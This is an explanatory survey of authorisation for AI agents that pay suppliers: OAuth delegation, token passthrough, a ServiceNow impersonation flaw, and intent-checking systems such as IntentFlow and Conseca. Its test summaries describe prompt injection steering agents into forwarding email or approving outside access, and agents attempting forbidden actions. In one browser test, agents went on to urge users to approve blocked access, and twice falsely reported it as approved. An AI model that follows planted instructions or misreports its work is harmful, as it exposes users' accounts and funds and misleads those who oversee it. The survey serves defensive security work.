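Common agent frameworks leave the confused deputy problem to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. The audit looked for a fixed check that runs after the model calls a tool and before the tool executes, compares the actual argument values with a policy, and denies the call if anything goes wrong.

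All three let the developer choose which tools an agent has. The paper calls this capability gating, which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. By default, none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. A fraudster's account number is a valid string, so it passes a format check. Developers can add their own check or a human approval step, and Stripe's restricted keys limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform. The audit didn't cover any checks that Stripe's own servers may make.

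Mellafe Zuvic scripted a tool call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's and ran it against a mock payment system. LangChain's default code made the change. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a policy engine built for the study, because the new account wasn't on the operator's list of verified accounts.

The scripted call shows how a framework handles a bad request, but not how often models make one. A companion test measured this in 27 models by presenting a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time and the 15 flagship models 19% of the time, though one flagship model never attempted it. Rates varied widely within both groups, and the tasks all come from one researcher.

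ScopeGate applies four tests to each call and denies anything that fails one:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must have permitted values.
3. Any amount of money must be a real number within a set range.
4. Where the operator requires it, the call must come with a trusted one-time key, which prevents the same payment from running twice.

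An early version of the engine let through an amount of "not a number", because that value never counts as greater than the limit. The corrected version blocked all 48 handwritten attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could adapt. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The engine's own designer ran these tests and they were small, but the results are what one would expect from code that compares an account number with a list.

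ScopeGate wouldn't solve the problem with Lee, though. Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorisation as a decision about a concrete call in the context of its user and session, but the published procedure uses only the one-time key from that context, so it would return the same result for Dana and Lee on V17. A fixed list of accounts is enough when a payment is wrong whoever requests it, but the policy also needs the user's identity when the same payment is right for one person and wrong for another.

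### Impersonation and delegation

Many services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, a piece of data that the receiving service accepts in place of a login. The token often contains signed claims, such as who the user is and when the token expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) standardised a way to trade one token for another and distinguished two ways for an agent to act for a user.

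Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Dana, and the payment service can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both of them. A delegation token for the payment service might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "scope": "pay-invoice",
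  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payables-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "email-reader" }
  }
}
```

The claims give, in order, the issuer, the service that should accept the token (its audience), the expiry time in seconds since 1970, and the permitted kind of action. The `sub` claim identifies Dana, the user. The outer `act` claim identifies the agent acting for her now, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed it the task.

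To get this token, the payables agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents Dana and another that represents itself, and specifies where it will use the new one. The server validates both. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` claim that lists who can act for her, and the server can check the agent against it. The server then issues the new token. The standard makes the agent's own token optional, and if the agent leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token. The standard also doesn't require the server to record the agent, so a company that wants delegation has to configure the server to do so.

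| How the agent logs in | Can the payer rule check the user? | Can a rule restrict the agent separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | No | Yes |
| The user's password | Yes | No |
| Impersonation token | Yes | No |
| Delegation token | Yes | Yes |

A delegation token puts Lee's name in the `sub` claim, and the payer rule blocks Lee's request. The company can also require both the user and the agent to have permission, so the agent can't exceed its own limits when it works for someone senior.

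Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. The inner `act` claims, which record earlier agents, are only for information. Under the standard, then, the payment service can't refuse Dana's payment on the grounds that the email reader appears in the token's history. A company that wants to refuse such payments has to get evidence of the email reader's involvement from another source, such as the event graph that FORGE keeps.

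Companies also record these identities inconsistently. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards define no consistent format, across different kinds of token, for showing that an agent is acting for a user. A policy that finds the agent's name in one organisation's tokens may not find it in another's. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the internet's standards body, gives the registered software, the authorising user and the acting party separate claims in the token, and adds a label for the kind of entity the actor is.

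### Why agents shouldn't pass tokens along

An agent's tools could avoid the extra work of token exchange by forwarding whatever token they receive. Suppose the agent sends Dana's token to a vendor-lookup server, which forwards it to the payment service. If the payment service accepts it, any server the agent sends the token to can make payments in Dana's name. The log would show the payables agent as the actor, although the lookup server made the call.

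The Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and requires a server to verify that each token it receives was meant for that server. Practical DevSecOps' *What is the Token Passthrough Vulnerability?* adds that the service at the end of the chain may rely on the server in the middle to check the token, in which case neither checks it.

Under the protocol, the lookup server would need a separate token for the payment service. It could request one through token exchange, and the authorisation server could refuse, since a lookup tool does not need to make payments. If the authorisation server issued a delegation token, the token would name the lookup server as the current actor, and the payment policy could refuse the call on that basis. These protections depend on the authorisation server because, according to the protocol, binding a token to its audience works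 only where that server supports it.

### What a signed token proves

The payment service verifies the signature on Dana's token to confirm that its claims came unaltered from the authorisation server. It also checks the audience and expiry claims to confirm that the token is meant for this service and has not expired. A fraudster cannot pass these checks just by typing Dana's name into a request.

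A token's signature doesn't establish who is presenting it. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some systems reduce this risk by requiring the caller to prove, with each request, that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so a thief would need the key as well.

Even when the right agent presents the token, it may no longer be following Dana's instructions. Suppose the agent gets a valid token, then reads an invoice with a planted instruction and follows it. The token's signature still verifies, Dana is still a payer, and the agent is still her agent, but the attacker chose the payment it proposes. Attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running, wouldn't reveal the change either, because the software is the same.

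*SoK*, a survey of agent security research by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), describes a mismatch between trust and authorisation, in which an agent's permissions stay as they were when it logged in while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. The survey also offers a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes protected files if the program finishes. Predicting whether this agent will delete the files would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general.

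The proof is sound but matters less for runtime policies than Shi and colleagues suggest. An enforcement point can block the agent's attempt to delete the files without having predicted it. The harder case is an action that Dana has permission to take but didn't ask for, because her identity alone isn't enough to decide whether to allow it.

### A stranger with an administrator's identity

A token reliably identifies a person only if the process that linked it to them is sound. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw in this process at ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. According to AppOmni, these connections used the same built-in secret for every customer. Anyone who presented that secret could then link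 themselves to a user's account with just the user's email address, without a password or a second form of authentication.

A stranger could impersonate an administrator and have an AI agent work with the administrator's permissions. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created a new account with full administrative rights. With the agent, one message was enough to take control of the system. AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly harmless without the agent, since an attacker could send messages in someone's name but not receive the replies.

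ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni reported it, and later removed the example agent that Costello used. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. ServiceNow's description confirms the impersonation, but AppOmni's claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far calls for caution because AppOmni sells protection against such flaws.

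A runtime policy that let only administrators create accounts wouldn't have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the presented context identified the attacker as an administrator. A rule barring all agents from creating administrator accounts would have blocked it, because that rule doesn't depend on the user's identity.

### When an identity is out of date

An identity can also be genuine and correctly linked but no longer valid. Suppose Dana changes jobs and the company revokes her agent's access to the payment service. If the service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the agent's current token keeps working until it expires.

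If tokens last 60 minutes and an agent replaces each one only when it expires, the agent's current token is equally likely to be any age from 0 to 60 minutes when the company revokes access at a random moment. The token therefore has 30 minutes left on average. An agent that makes ten calls a minute will make about 300 more calls after the revocation, or 600 if the token was brand new. Someone who expects to lose access can get close to 600 by having the agent fetch a new token just beforehand.

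Token exchange can prolong an agent's access after its token is revoked. Jones and colleagues note that revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens obtained with it, although a particular system may do so. Suppose the company revokes a token just after issuing it, and the authorisation server doesn't check for revocation when it exchanges tokens. The agent can trade the old token in its last minute for a new one that lasts another hour. The agent then keeps its access for almost two hours, long enough for nearly 1,200 calls.

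Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay and the number of calls proportionally. With the one-minute token used in one of the standard's examples, the average delay would fall to 30 seconds and the number of calls to five. But the agent would then need 60 tokens an hour, and an outage at the authorisation server would stop its work within a minute.

The alternative is to check with the authorisation server or staff directory on each call. This removes nearly all of the delay but makes every call depend on another service. A company could accept short-lived tokens when the agent reads an invoice and require a fresh check when it makes a payment, since payments are rarer and harder to reverse.

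### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published a joint advisory in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a trusted registry of agents and refuse unlisted ones. Agents should prove their identity again before each privileged call. The advisory warns that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. It also says agents should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

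Following these recommendations would prevent most of the identity failures described here. The advisory still recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now, which would probably exclude paying suppliers.

NIST largely agrees about identity but is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

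The institute's post on those comments argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. According to the post, existing standards, including OAuth, already cover much of what companies need. Consumer services are harder, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The post also warns against asking users for approval too often, since they learn to click "allow" without reading the requests.

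NIST hasn't yet turned these views into a standard or a tested design. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, now titles its project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, using "SI" (for "super intelligence") where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones. It is still deciding on the project's scope and whether to build a working demonstration.

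## Intent: what the action is for

A valid token can establish who Dana is, but the invoice rule also depends on what she asked for, so the decision point needs an attribute that describes what she wanted. No database holds Dana's intentions, so a person or a program has to infer them from other evidence.

### From purposes to plans

Database researchers faced this problem long before it arose for AI agents. In purpose-based access control, an organisation labels personal data with the purposes for which people may or may not use it, and anyone who wants the data declares a purpose. A hospital, for example, might let its clerks read patients' addresses for billing but not for marketing. The database software compares the declared purpose with the labels and can rewrite a query to return only the permitted data. Zhu and Wang (2026) relate their design for agents to this work in *Intent-Governed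 Tool Authorization for AI Agents*.

The comparison is easy, but a clerk who wants addresses for marketing can declare "billing", and the query looks the same either way. A definition that Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed in 2012 explains why. An action is for a purpose, in their definition, if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. Reading an address can be part of a plan to send a bill or a plan to send an advertisement, so the read alone seldom reveals the clerk's purpose. An auditor who later finds that no bill went out has better evidence, but a runtime policy has to allow or deny the request when the clerk makes it.

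Tool calls are ambiguous in the same way. An agent that looks up V17's bank details may be about to pay an invoice, answer a question about the supplier or send the details to a fraudster.

### Request, reason, purpose and effect

Writers on agent security use "intent" to mean several different things, and a policy can fail if it checks for one when its author meant another.

| Meaning | In the payment example | What it is evidence of |
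|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Dana writes "Settle V17's invoice" | What Dana asked for, as far as her words specify it |
| The agent's stated reason | "Paying V17 because its invoice is overdue" | What the model wrote about its own call |
| The deployer's purpose | The company runs this agent to pay suppliers | Which kinds of task the agent may do at all |
| The action's effect | 8,400 goes to the account on V17's record | What actually happened |

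Zhu and Wang divide the request further, into three kinds of intent. Expressed intent is the wording of the user's authenticated message, inferred intent is how the software interprets that wording, and authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the company's existing permissions allow. All three depend on the message, not on what Dana was thinking. If she types V71 by mistake, her expressed intent is still to pay V71, and a policy that works perfectly will let the agent pay it.

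A tool call can match the user's request and still do something the user didn't ask for. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an image-generation add-on whose hidden code sends the user's secret login key to an outside server. The user asked for a picture and the agent called the tool to make one, so comparing the request with the call reveals nothing wrong.

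A user can also authorise actions without naming them. If Dana tells the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's onboarding guide, Qu and colleagues would count those steps as authorised within the scope she delegated. The software then has to determine where that scope ends, using a document somebody else wrote.

### Four sources of an intent attribute

| Source | Who can make it false | What a vague request costs |
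|---|---|---|
| The agent declares its intent | The agent, or anyone whose text influences it | The agent fills the gap from whatever it has read |
| A model extracts the intent from the request | The model, by mistake; anyone who can get text into its input | Limits on vendors or amounts are missing or guessed |
| A model writes a policy for the task | The model, by mistake; anyone who can write to the context the developer trusts | The policy is too loose, or it blocks necessary steps |
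| The deployer fixes a profile in advance | Anyone who controls the company's rules or the agent's configuration | Nothing extra, because the profile never depends on the request |

#### The agent declares it

A company could add a "reason" field to every tool call and have the policy check it. This is easy to do, but the model filling in the field may have read a planted instruction. Planted text often presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, and even a model that isn't being deceptive may repeat that false explanation.

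*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. Planted text led them to try to give an outsider access to the user's account. In 53 runs the service refused the request, and none of the agents' final reports to the user described the planted instruction as outside the task. The agents wrote these reports afterward rather than as reasons attached to a call, but a reason field would come from the same model with the same text in its context.

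#### A model extracts it from the request

A separate model can read the user's request before the agent starts. In Zhu and Wang's design, this model's output becomes an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the user asked for, the resources involved, limits such as an amount, and an expiry time. Only the user's authenticated message can authorise anything, not attachments, web pages or tool results. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate permits one draft entry for about that amount, and a call for 2,350 fails.

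A certificate can only narrow the company's existing permissions. A bad certificate may therefore allow something Dana didn't ask for, but it can't allow something the company forbids to everyone.

Zhu and Wang tested three openly available models on 55 requests each. The models identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time but got the resource limits right only 18% to 58% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a certificate for a "payment" with no vendor specified would cover a payment to anyone.

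They then ran complete tasks through the system. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, it accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In 24 of these, the agent had inflated an amount, and in the other 16, a poisoned tool description had disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. None of the 40 took effect, because the gateway underneath held them as drafts.

The system was also hard to use. Of 108 legitimate trials, none finished without review and only 36 produced a draft, mostly because the agents wrote malformed calls. A stricter check on limits would have rejected all 40 bad drafts but cut the legitimate ones from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang designed that check after examining the failures, so it might do worse on new failures. They also didn't test the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the gateway alone.

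They recommend a certificate for each stage of a multi-stage request. Suppose Dana writes "Pay whatever is due this week." One certificate could let the agent find and list the invoices, and a second could let it pay the ones she picks. She has to answer one more question, but the second certificate then contains actual vendors and amounts.

#### A model writes a policy for the task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes a whole policy for each task. The model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of the user's email contacts. It doesn't read the emails themselves. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets a condition on the arguments and gives a reason in plain English. Ordinary code enforces the conditions, so nothing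 the agent reads later can change them.

In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out any requests in the urgent emails.

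The agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. With a fixed policy that blocked only deletions, it completed 12.2, but that policy didn't stop the forwarding. The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. The test shows that the idea can work but reveals little about how often a current model would write a bad policy.

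The developer's choice of which context to trust determines who can attack the policy. Trusting more context makes the policy more accurate but gives attackers more places to insert text. The prototype trusted file names, so an attacker who got the user to save an attachment with a carefully chosen name could pass text to the model that writes the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could carry instructions.

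Conseca also has trouble with requests whose details are in untrusted material. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy model can't predict which actions the agent will need, because it can't read the email. Dana's request to pay whatever is due this week has the same problem, because the vendors and amounts are in the invoices.

#### The deployer fixes a profile

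*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) defines intent through an Intent Profile, developed at Microsoft, which describes what an agent is for, which tasks it may do, which tools and data it may use, and what it must refuse. The profile draws on the organisation's rules, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, which take priority in that order if they conflict. The user's request is not part of the definition of intent. The software treats it as untrusted and checks it against the profile. A request to analyse a sample of prompt injection, for instance, would fit the profile of a security agent but not that of a travel agent.

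The researchers tested the profile on 887 interactions with 35 agents. A classifier had to sort each one as legitimate use, an innocent request outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse or an attack. It scored 45% with the agent's raw configuration and 79% with the profile, on a measure that averages across the four classes and penalises both misses and false alarms. On innocent requests outside the agent's job, the score rose from 8% to 76%. This is good evidence that a clear statement of purpose helps, but the classifier still makes many mistakes, so a company shouldn't treat its output as a fixed rule.

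A supplier who sends a hostile invoice can't change the profile, so the profile is harder for an outsider to falsify than the other three sources. An insider who can edit the agent's configuration can still change it, and Copty and colleagues assume that the documents behind it are authentic. The profile is also the least specific source. The accounts-payable agent exists to pay suppliers, and a payment to V71 fits that purpose even when Dana asked for one to V17. The company can use the profile as an outer limit on the agent's actions, but it still needs the request to check the details.

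### Verified rules with a model's arguments

Suppose the company wants to allow a payment only to the vendor the user named. In code, the rule takes two lines:

```
def allow_payment(requested_vendor, proposed_vendor):
    return requested_vendor == proposed_vendor
```

A program verifier can prove that this function returns true only when the two vendors match. Ordinary code can read the proposed vendor from the tool call. But the requested vendor comes from a sentence Dana wrote, which a model usually has to interpret.

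*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a system in which a model turns a plain-English security request into a Python policy and formal conditions that the policy must meet. Automatic tests and a verifier check the code, and the model revises it until it passes. The verifier proves a statement of the form {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, which means that if the preconditions hold before the policy *p* runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. When the agent proposes an action, a model fills in the policy's arguments from the agent's input and output and the surrounding context.

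VeriGuard's instructions to the policy-writing model include an example of this last step. The sample text is a request to email alex@example.com and a person called Dona. The expected result lists two addresses, and the second, dona@example.com, doesn't appear in the text. A policy that blocks outside addresses would then approve an address the model had guessed. This is only an illustration in a prompt, but it shows how a guess can enter a verified policy as a fact.

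If *x* is the text and *f*(*x*) is the model's reading of it, the engine computes *P*(*a*, *f*(*x*)), where *P* is the policy and *a* is the action. The proof covers *P* but not *f*, so a policy that applies its rule consistently can still fail as often as the model misreads the text.

In a test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made every decision correctly. In a test with rules about what particular users may do on websites, its accuracy was 95% to 97%, depending on the model. It caught at least 99% of the violations there, but the rules permitted 5% to 9% of the actions it refused. The results don't separate errors caused by bad policies from errors caused by misread arguments.

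Vague instructions also cause problems when VeriGuard writes the policy. It asks the user to resolve ambiguities, but if no user is available, it adopts the most plausible interpretation and then proves that the code implements that interpretation. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to check that the formal conditions express what the user meant.

A narrower set of questions gives the model less room for error. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call to a fixed set of records. Ordinary code fills in the ones it can, such as whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A model chooses from a short list of values for the ones that require understanding language, such as whether an argument came from untrusted content. A solver then searches the possible combinations of values for any that the policy would allow but a safety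 requirement forbids, and administrators deploy the policy only if the solver finds none.

An attacker can't add a new rule by writing text, but may still get the model to choose the wrong value from the list. If the model marks a planted account number as supplied by the user, the verified policy will treat it as if the user had supplied it.

With ActGov, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo with any of four models, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable tasks. Without a defense, 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 4% to 11% on AgentDyn. When there was no attack, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 77% of AgentDyn tasks without ActGov and 60% with it. That fell to 10% with a policy developed on AgentDojo's tasks, so a company would probably have to develop a policy for its own tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured the whole system, so attackers who targeted the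 model that fills in the records might succeed more often than these results suggest.

### IntentFlow and the wrong value from a trusted source

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) measured what checking intent adds to checking where a value came from. In its main example, a user asks for a report to go to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy and nobody has planted anything, but the address is wrong. The agent makes the same kind of mistake if Dana asks it to pay V17 and it pays V71, a genuine supplier with an accurate record.

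Their system, IntentFlow, sits between the agent and its tools. It applies its strictest check to arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, such as email recipients, attachments, meeting participants, file paths and endpoints (the network addresses of services). A value *v* passes only if two conditions hold:

safe(*v*) = (the user's intent authorises *v*) and (the policy accepts *v*'s source for this argument)

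For the first condition, IntentFlow compares the value with an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorised. A hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses, and a registry does the same for endpoint names. IntentFlow also accepts any value that appears word for word in the request, but its strictest version still requires an endpoint to match the one it derived from the request.

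The most relevant test used 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, along with 50 legitimate tasks:

| Check | Attacks executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the value only | 50 | 50 |
| Intent only | 2 | 50 |
| Intent and source, without the endpoint registry | 11 | 50 |
| Exact match with the request's wording | 0 | 34 |
| Full IntentFlow | 0 | 50 |

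The source check was certain to fail because the researchers chose only trusted sources. Its result shows a blind spot, but not how often such mistakes happen. The intent check approved two attacks because the benchmark had supplied contracts that wrongly listed the attacker's endpoint.

Adding the source check without the registry gave worse results than checking intent alone. When this version couldn't determine which endpoint the user meant, it relied on the source, which was trusted, so it allowed all 10 endpoint attacks. The exact-match check, a simplified version of a defence called CaMeL, blocked every attack but also rejected 16 legitimate tasks where the user referred to a person or an endpoint by another name.

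A separate test on endpoints had 30 attacks and 30 legitimate tasks. Blocking every endpoint that IntentFlow couldn't resolve stopped all the attacks but let only 14 of the legitimate tasks finish. Allowing those endpoints instead (failing open) let 5 attacks through, and still only 14 legitimate tasks finished. Asking the user about them stopped all the attacks and let 28 legitimate tasks finish, on the assumption that the user always answered correctly.

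The main benchmark covered a wider range of 200 attacks. Checking only the source let 101 through, checking only intent let 74 through, and full IntentFlow let 24 through. All 24 changed content such as an email's subject line, a file or a calendar entry. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, paths and similar arguments succeeded. IntentFlow can therefore ensure that an email goes to the right person, but the email may still contain an attacker's text.

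Ameur and colleagues also wrote 42 attacks for an adversary who knows how the system works. The ten that tried to corrupt the record of the user's intent and the six that tried to corrupt the aliases all failed. Four others succeeded, each by hiding an attacker's address or instruction in a content field. The researchers describe the results as optimistic because they had these kinds of attack in mind when they strengthened IntentFlow. In another test, a live agent based on GPT-4o mini proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

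The main limitation is that the benchmark supplied the correct intent for nearly every task. When a model extracted the intent instead, none of 400 decisions changed, but Ameur and colleagues conclude only that their requests were too easy to test extraction. The low accuracy on resource limits in Zhu and Wang's tests suggests that extraction could be much harder elsewhere, although those tests used different models and tasks. The benchmark also supplied the list of arguments that needed the strict check. When software had to identify these arguments for unfamiliar tools, it missed 26% of them.

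The rule that accepts any value in the request can accept a value the user ruled out. If Dana writes "Pay V17, not V71", both numbers are in her message, so a policy that used the same rule for vendor numbers would allow either payment.

### What an approval is evidence of

The version of IntentFlow that asks the user sent 40 of the 50 trusted-source attacks to a simulated person who never made a mistake. If a real person wrongly approved one in ten of these, about four would succeed. The protection depends mostly on how accurately people answer, which the study didn't measure.

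An approval shows that a person said yes to what was on the screen. If a manager's screen shows V17, 8,400 and an invoice number, approval is good evidence that the manager wanted to pay that invoice, but it is no evidence about the bank account, which the manager never saw. Even an approval tied to one exact call can cover details that the screen left out.

Conseca's email example contains a mismatch of this kind. Before the agent starts, developers can ask the user to approve a policy using its plain-English reasons. Under the reason given in the example, the recipient must be one of the user's work contacts. But the code accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including bob@work.com.example.net, which is at a different domain. A user who relied on the explanation would be agreeing to a narrower rule than the software enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such differences.

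The agent shouldn't write the description that the approver reads. Zhu and Wang warn that a draft can carry misleading content into a human review, and a reviewer would have had to reject all 40 bad drafts in their tests. The tests had no human reviewers, so the results don't show how many of those drafts would have been approved.

#### When the agent gives the approval

An approval is even weaker evidence if the agent can give it. Many services show a consent screen before they let another company's software into an account, so that the account holder decides. A browser agent working in the user's logged-in session can press the approval button, and the service can't distinguish the agent's click from the user's.

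Hossen built a test site with two such decisions. In one, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a short note planted on that page presented approving an outside application as part of the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the planted note gave a web address where the service would send the account's billing events. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

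| Condition | Runs | Unauthorised approvals or registrations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Planted note, with a written instruction that only the user's task can authorise access | 10 | 7 |
| Planted note, with a check at the service | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless note | 92 | 0 |

The written instruction was much more effective on an earlier version of the site, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. But that version's code labelled the planted note as untrusted, and its addresses named the attacker's role, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Attack success rates also depend on the note. On that earlier site, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with an older OpenAI model.

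Hossen fixed a list of what the user's task authorised before the agent read any page, and the service checked requests against it. The list named the exact application and account, or the exact web address. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, often more than once, and the service refused it every time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user's task had named the action.

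In one variation, the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused each time. A list that named only the application would have let these approvals through. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight of its runs and didn't approve.

As with IntentFlow, the test gave the check a correct statement of intent. The lists came from the test's configuration or from a program that recognised only two forms of request. A request to "complete any pending setup tasks" names no web address, so the check refuses every address, even a legitimate one, until the user restates the request. Hossen's pages contained only the attacker's addresses, so the tests don't show how often such refusals would inconvenience real users.

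Refused requests could still be approved later. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an outside application, the agent advised the user in its final report to approve the access. In two others, it reported that the access had been approved when it hadn't. If a user follows the agent's advice, the service will have a genuine approval from the account holder for something the attacker wanted. Hossen therefore recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, rather than through the agent's summary.

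## Risk: labels, scores and session history

People who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests, so a company will want to require approval only for risky actions. The policy then needs facts about risk, which can come from labels, scores or session history. A label is a fixed description of a tool or document, such as "read-only" or "confidential". A score is a number that software computes from several signals when a request arrives. A session history records what the agent has already done. The approval rule for payments depends on this history.

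### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier attach annotations that describe the tool's behaviour. Four of them bear on risk:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value to assume if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
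| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

By default, a client (the software that connects an agent to tools) should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data and reach outsiders. A client that follows this rule fails closed when an annotation is missing.

False annotations are a harder problem, because the supplier writes them. A malicious supplier can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes the argument behind this wording. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations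 from untrusted servers. The specification leaves each client to decide how much weight to give untrusted annotations.

A client can trust some annotations from an unknown supplier more than others. It can safely believe a label that marks a tool as destructive, since the worst result is an unnecessary question to the user. But if the client skips that question because a tool is labelled read-only, and the label is false, the user could lose files.

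Most clients don't distinguish trusted from untrusted servers in practice. According to the Model Context Protocol post, they treat the user's decision to install a server as the sign of trust. An honest supplier can also get an annotation wrong. "Outside" might mean outside the company's network or outside the machine that runs the tool, so two careful suppliers could label the same vendor-lookup tool differently.

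### How often tool labels are missing or wrong

Missing labels are common. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected data on 98,291 tools from internet-reachable servers in the protocol's official registry and found that 26% had no annotations. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four annotation fields on every one. Without that publisher, 47% of tools had no annotations.

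In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) sampled servers that people install on their own computers. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, 59% of which had no annotations. Every server had annotations on either all of its tools or none, so the gaps seem to come more from developers' habits than from doubts about particular tools.

Neither survey compared the annotations with the tools' actual behaviour. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Neither Side Confirms*, using source code. They sampled tools that looked destructive from 1,000 projects in the registry, and language models examined the code and confirmed that 269 were. The researchers calculated that even if every application asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the tool would still run without approval in about 5.4% of the pairings of an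 application with a destructive tool, because its own label marked it as safe and its server didn't ask the user either. Including destructive tools that the first search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

False "safe" labels therefore seem much rarer than missing ones. Some of the 5.4% may be accurate, because human reviewers judged a few of the actions that the models had called destructive to be reversible or harmless. But the figure describes ordinary software, and an attacker who publishes a tool can deliberately give it a false label.

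The cautious defaults would also cause more unnecessary prompts. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairings in which an application asks the user would rise from about 33% to 83%.

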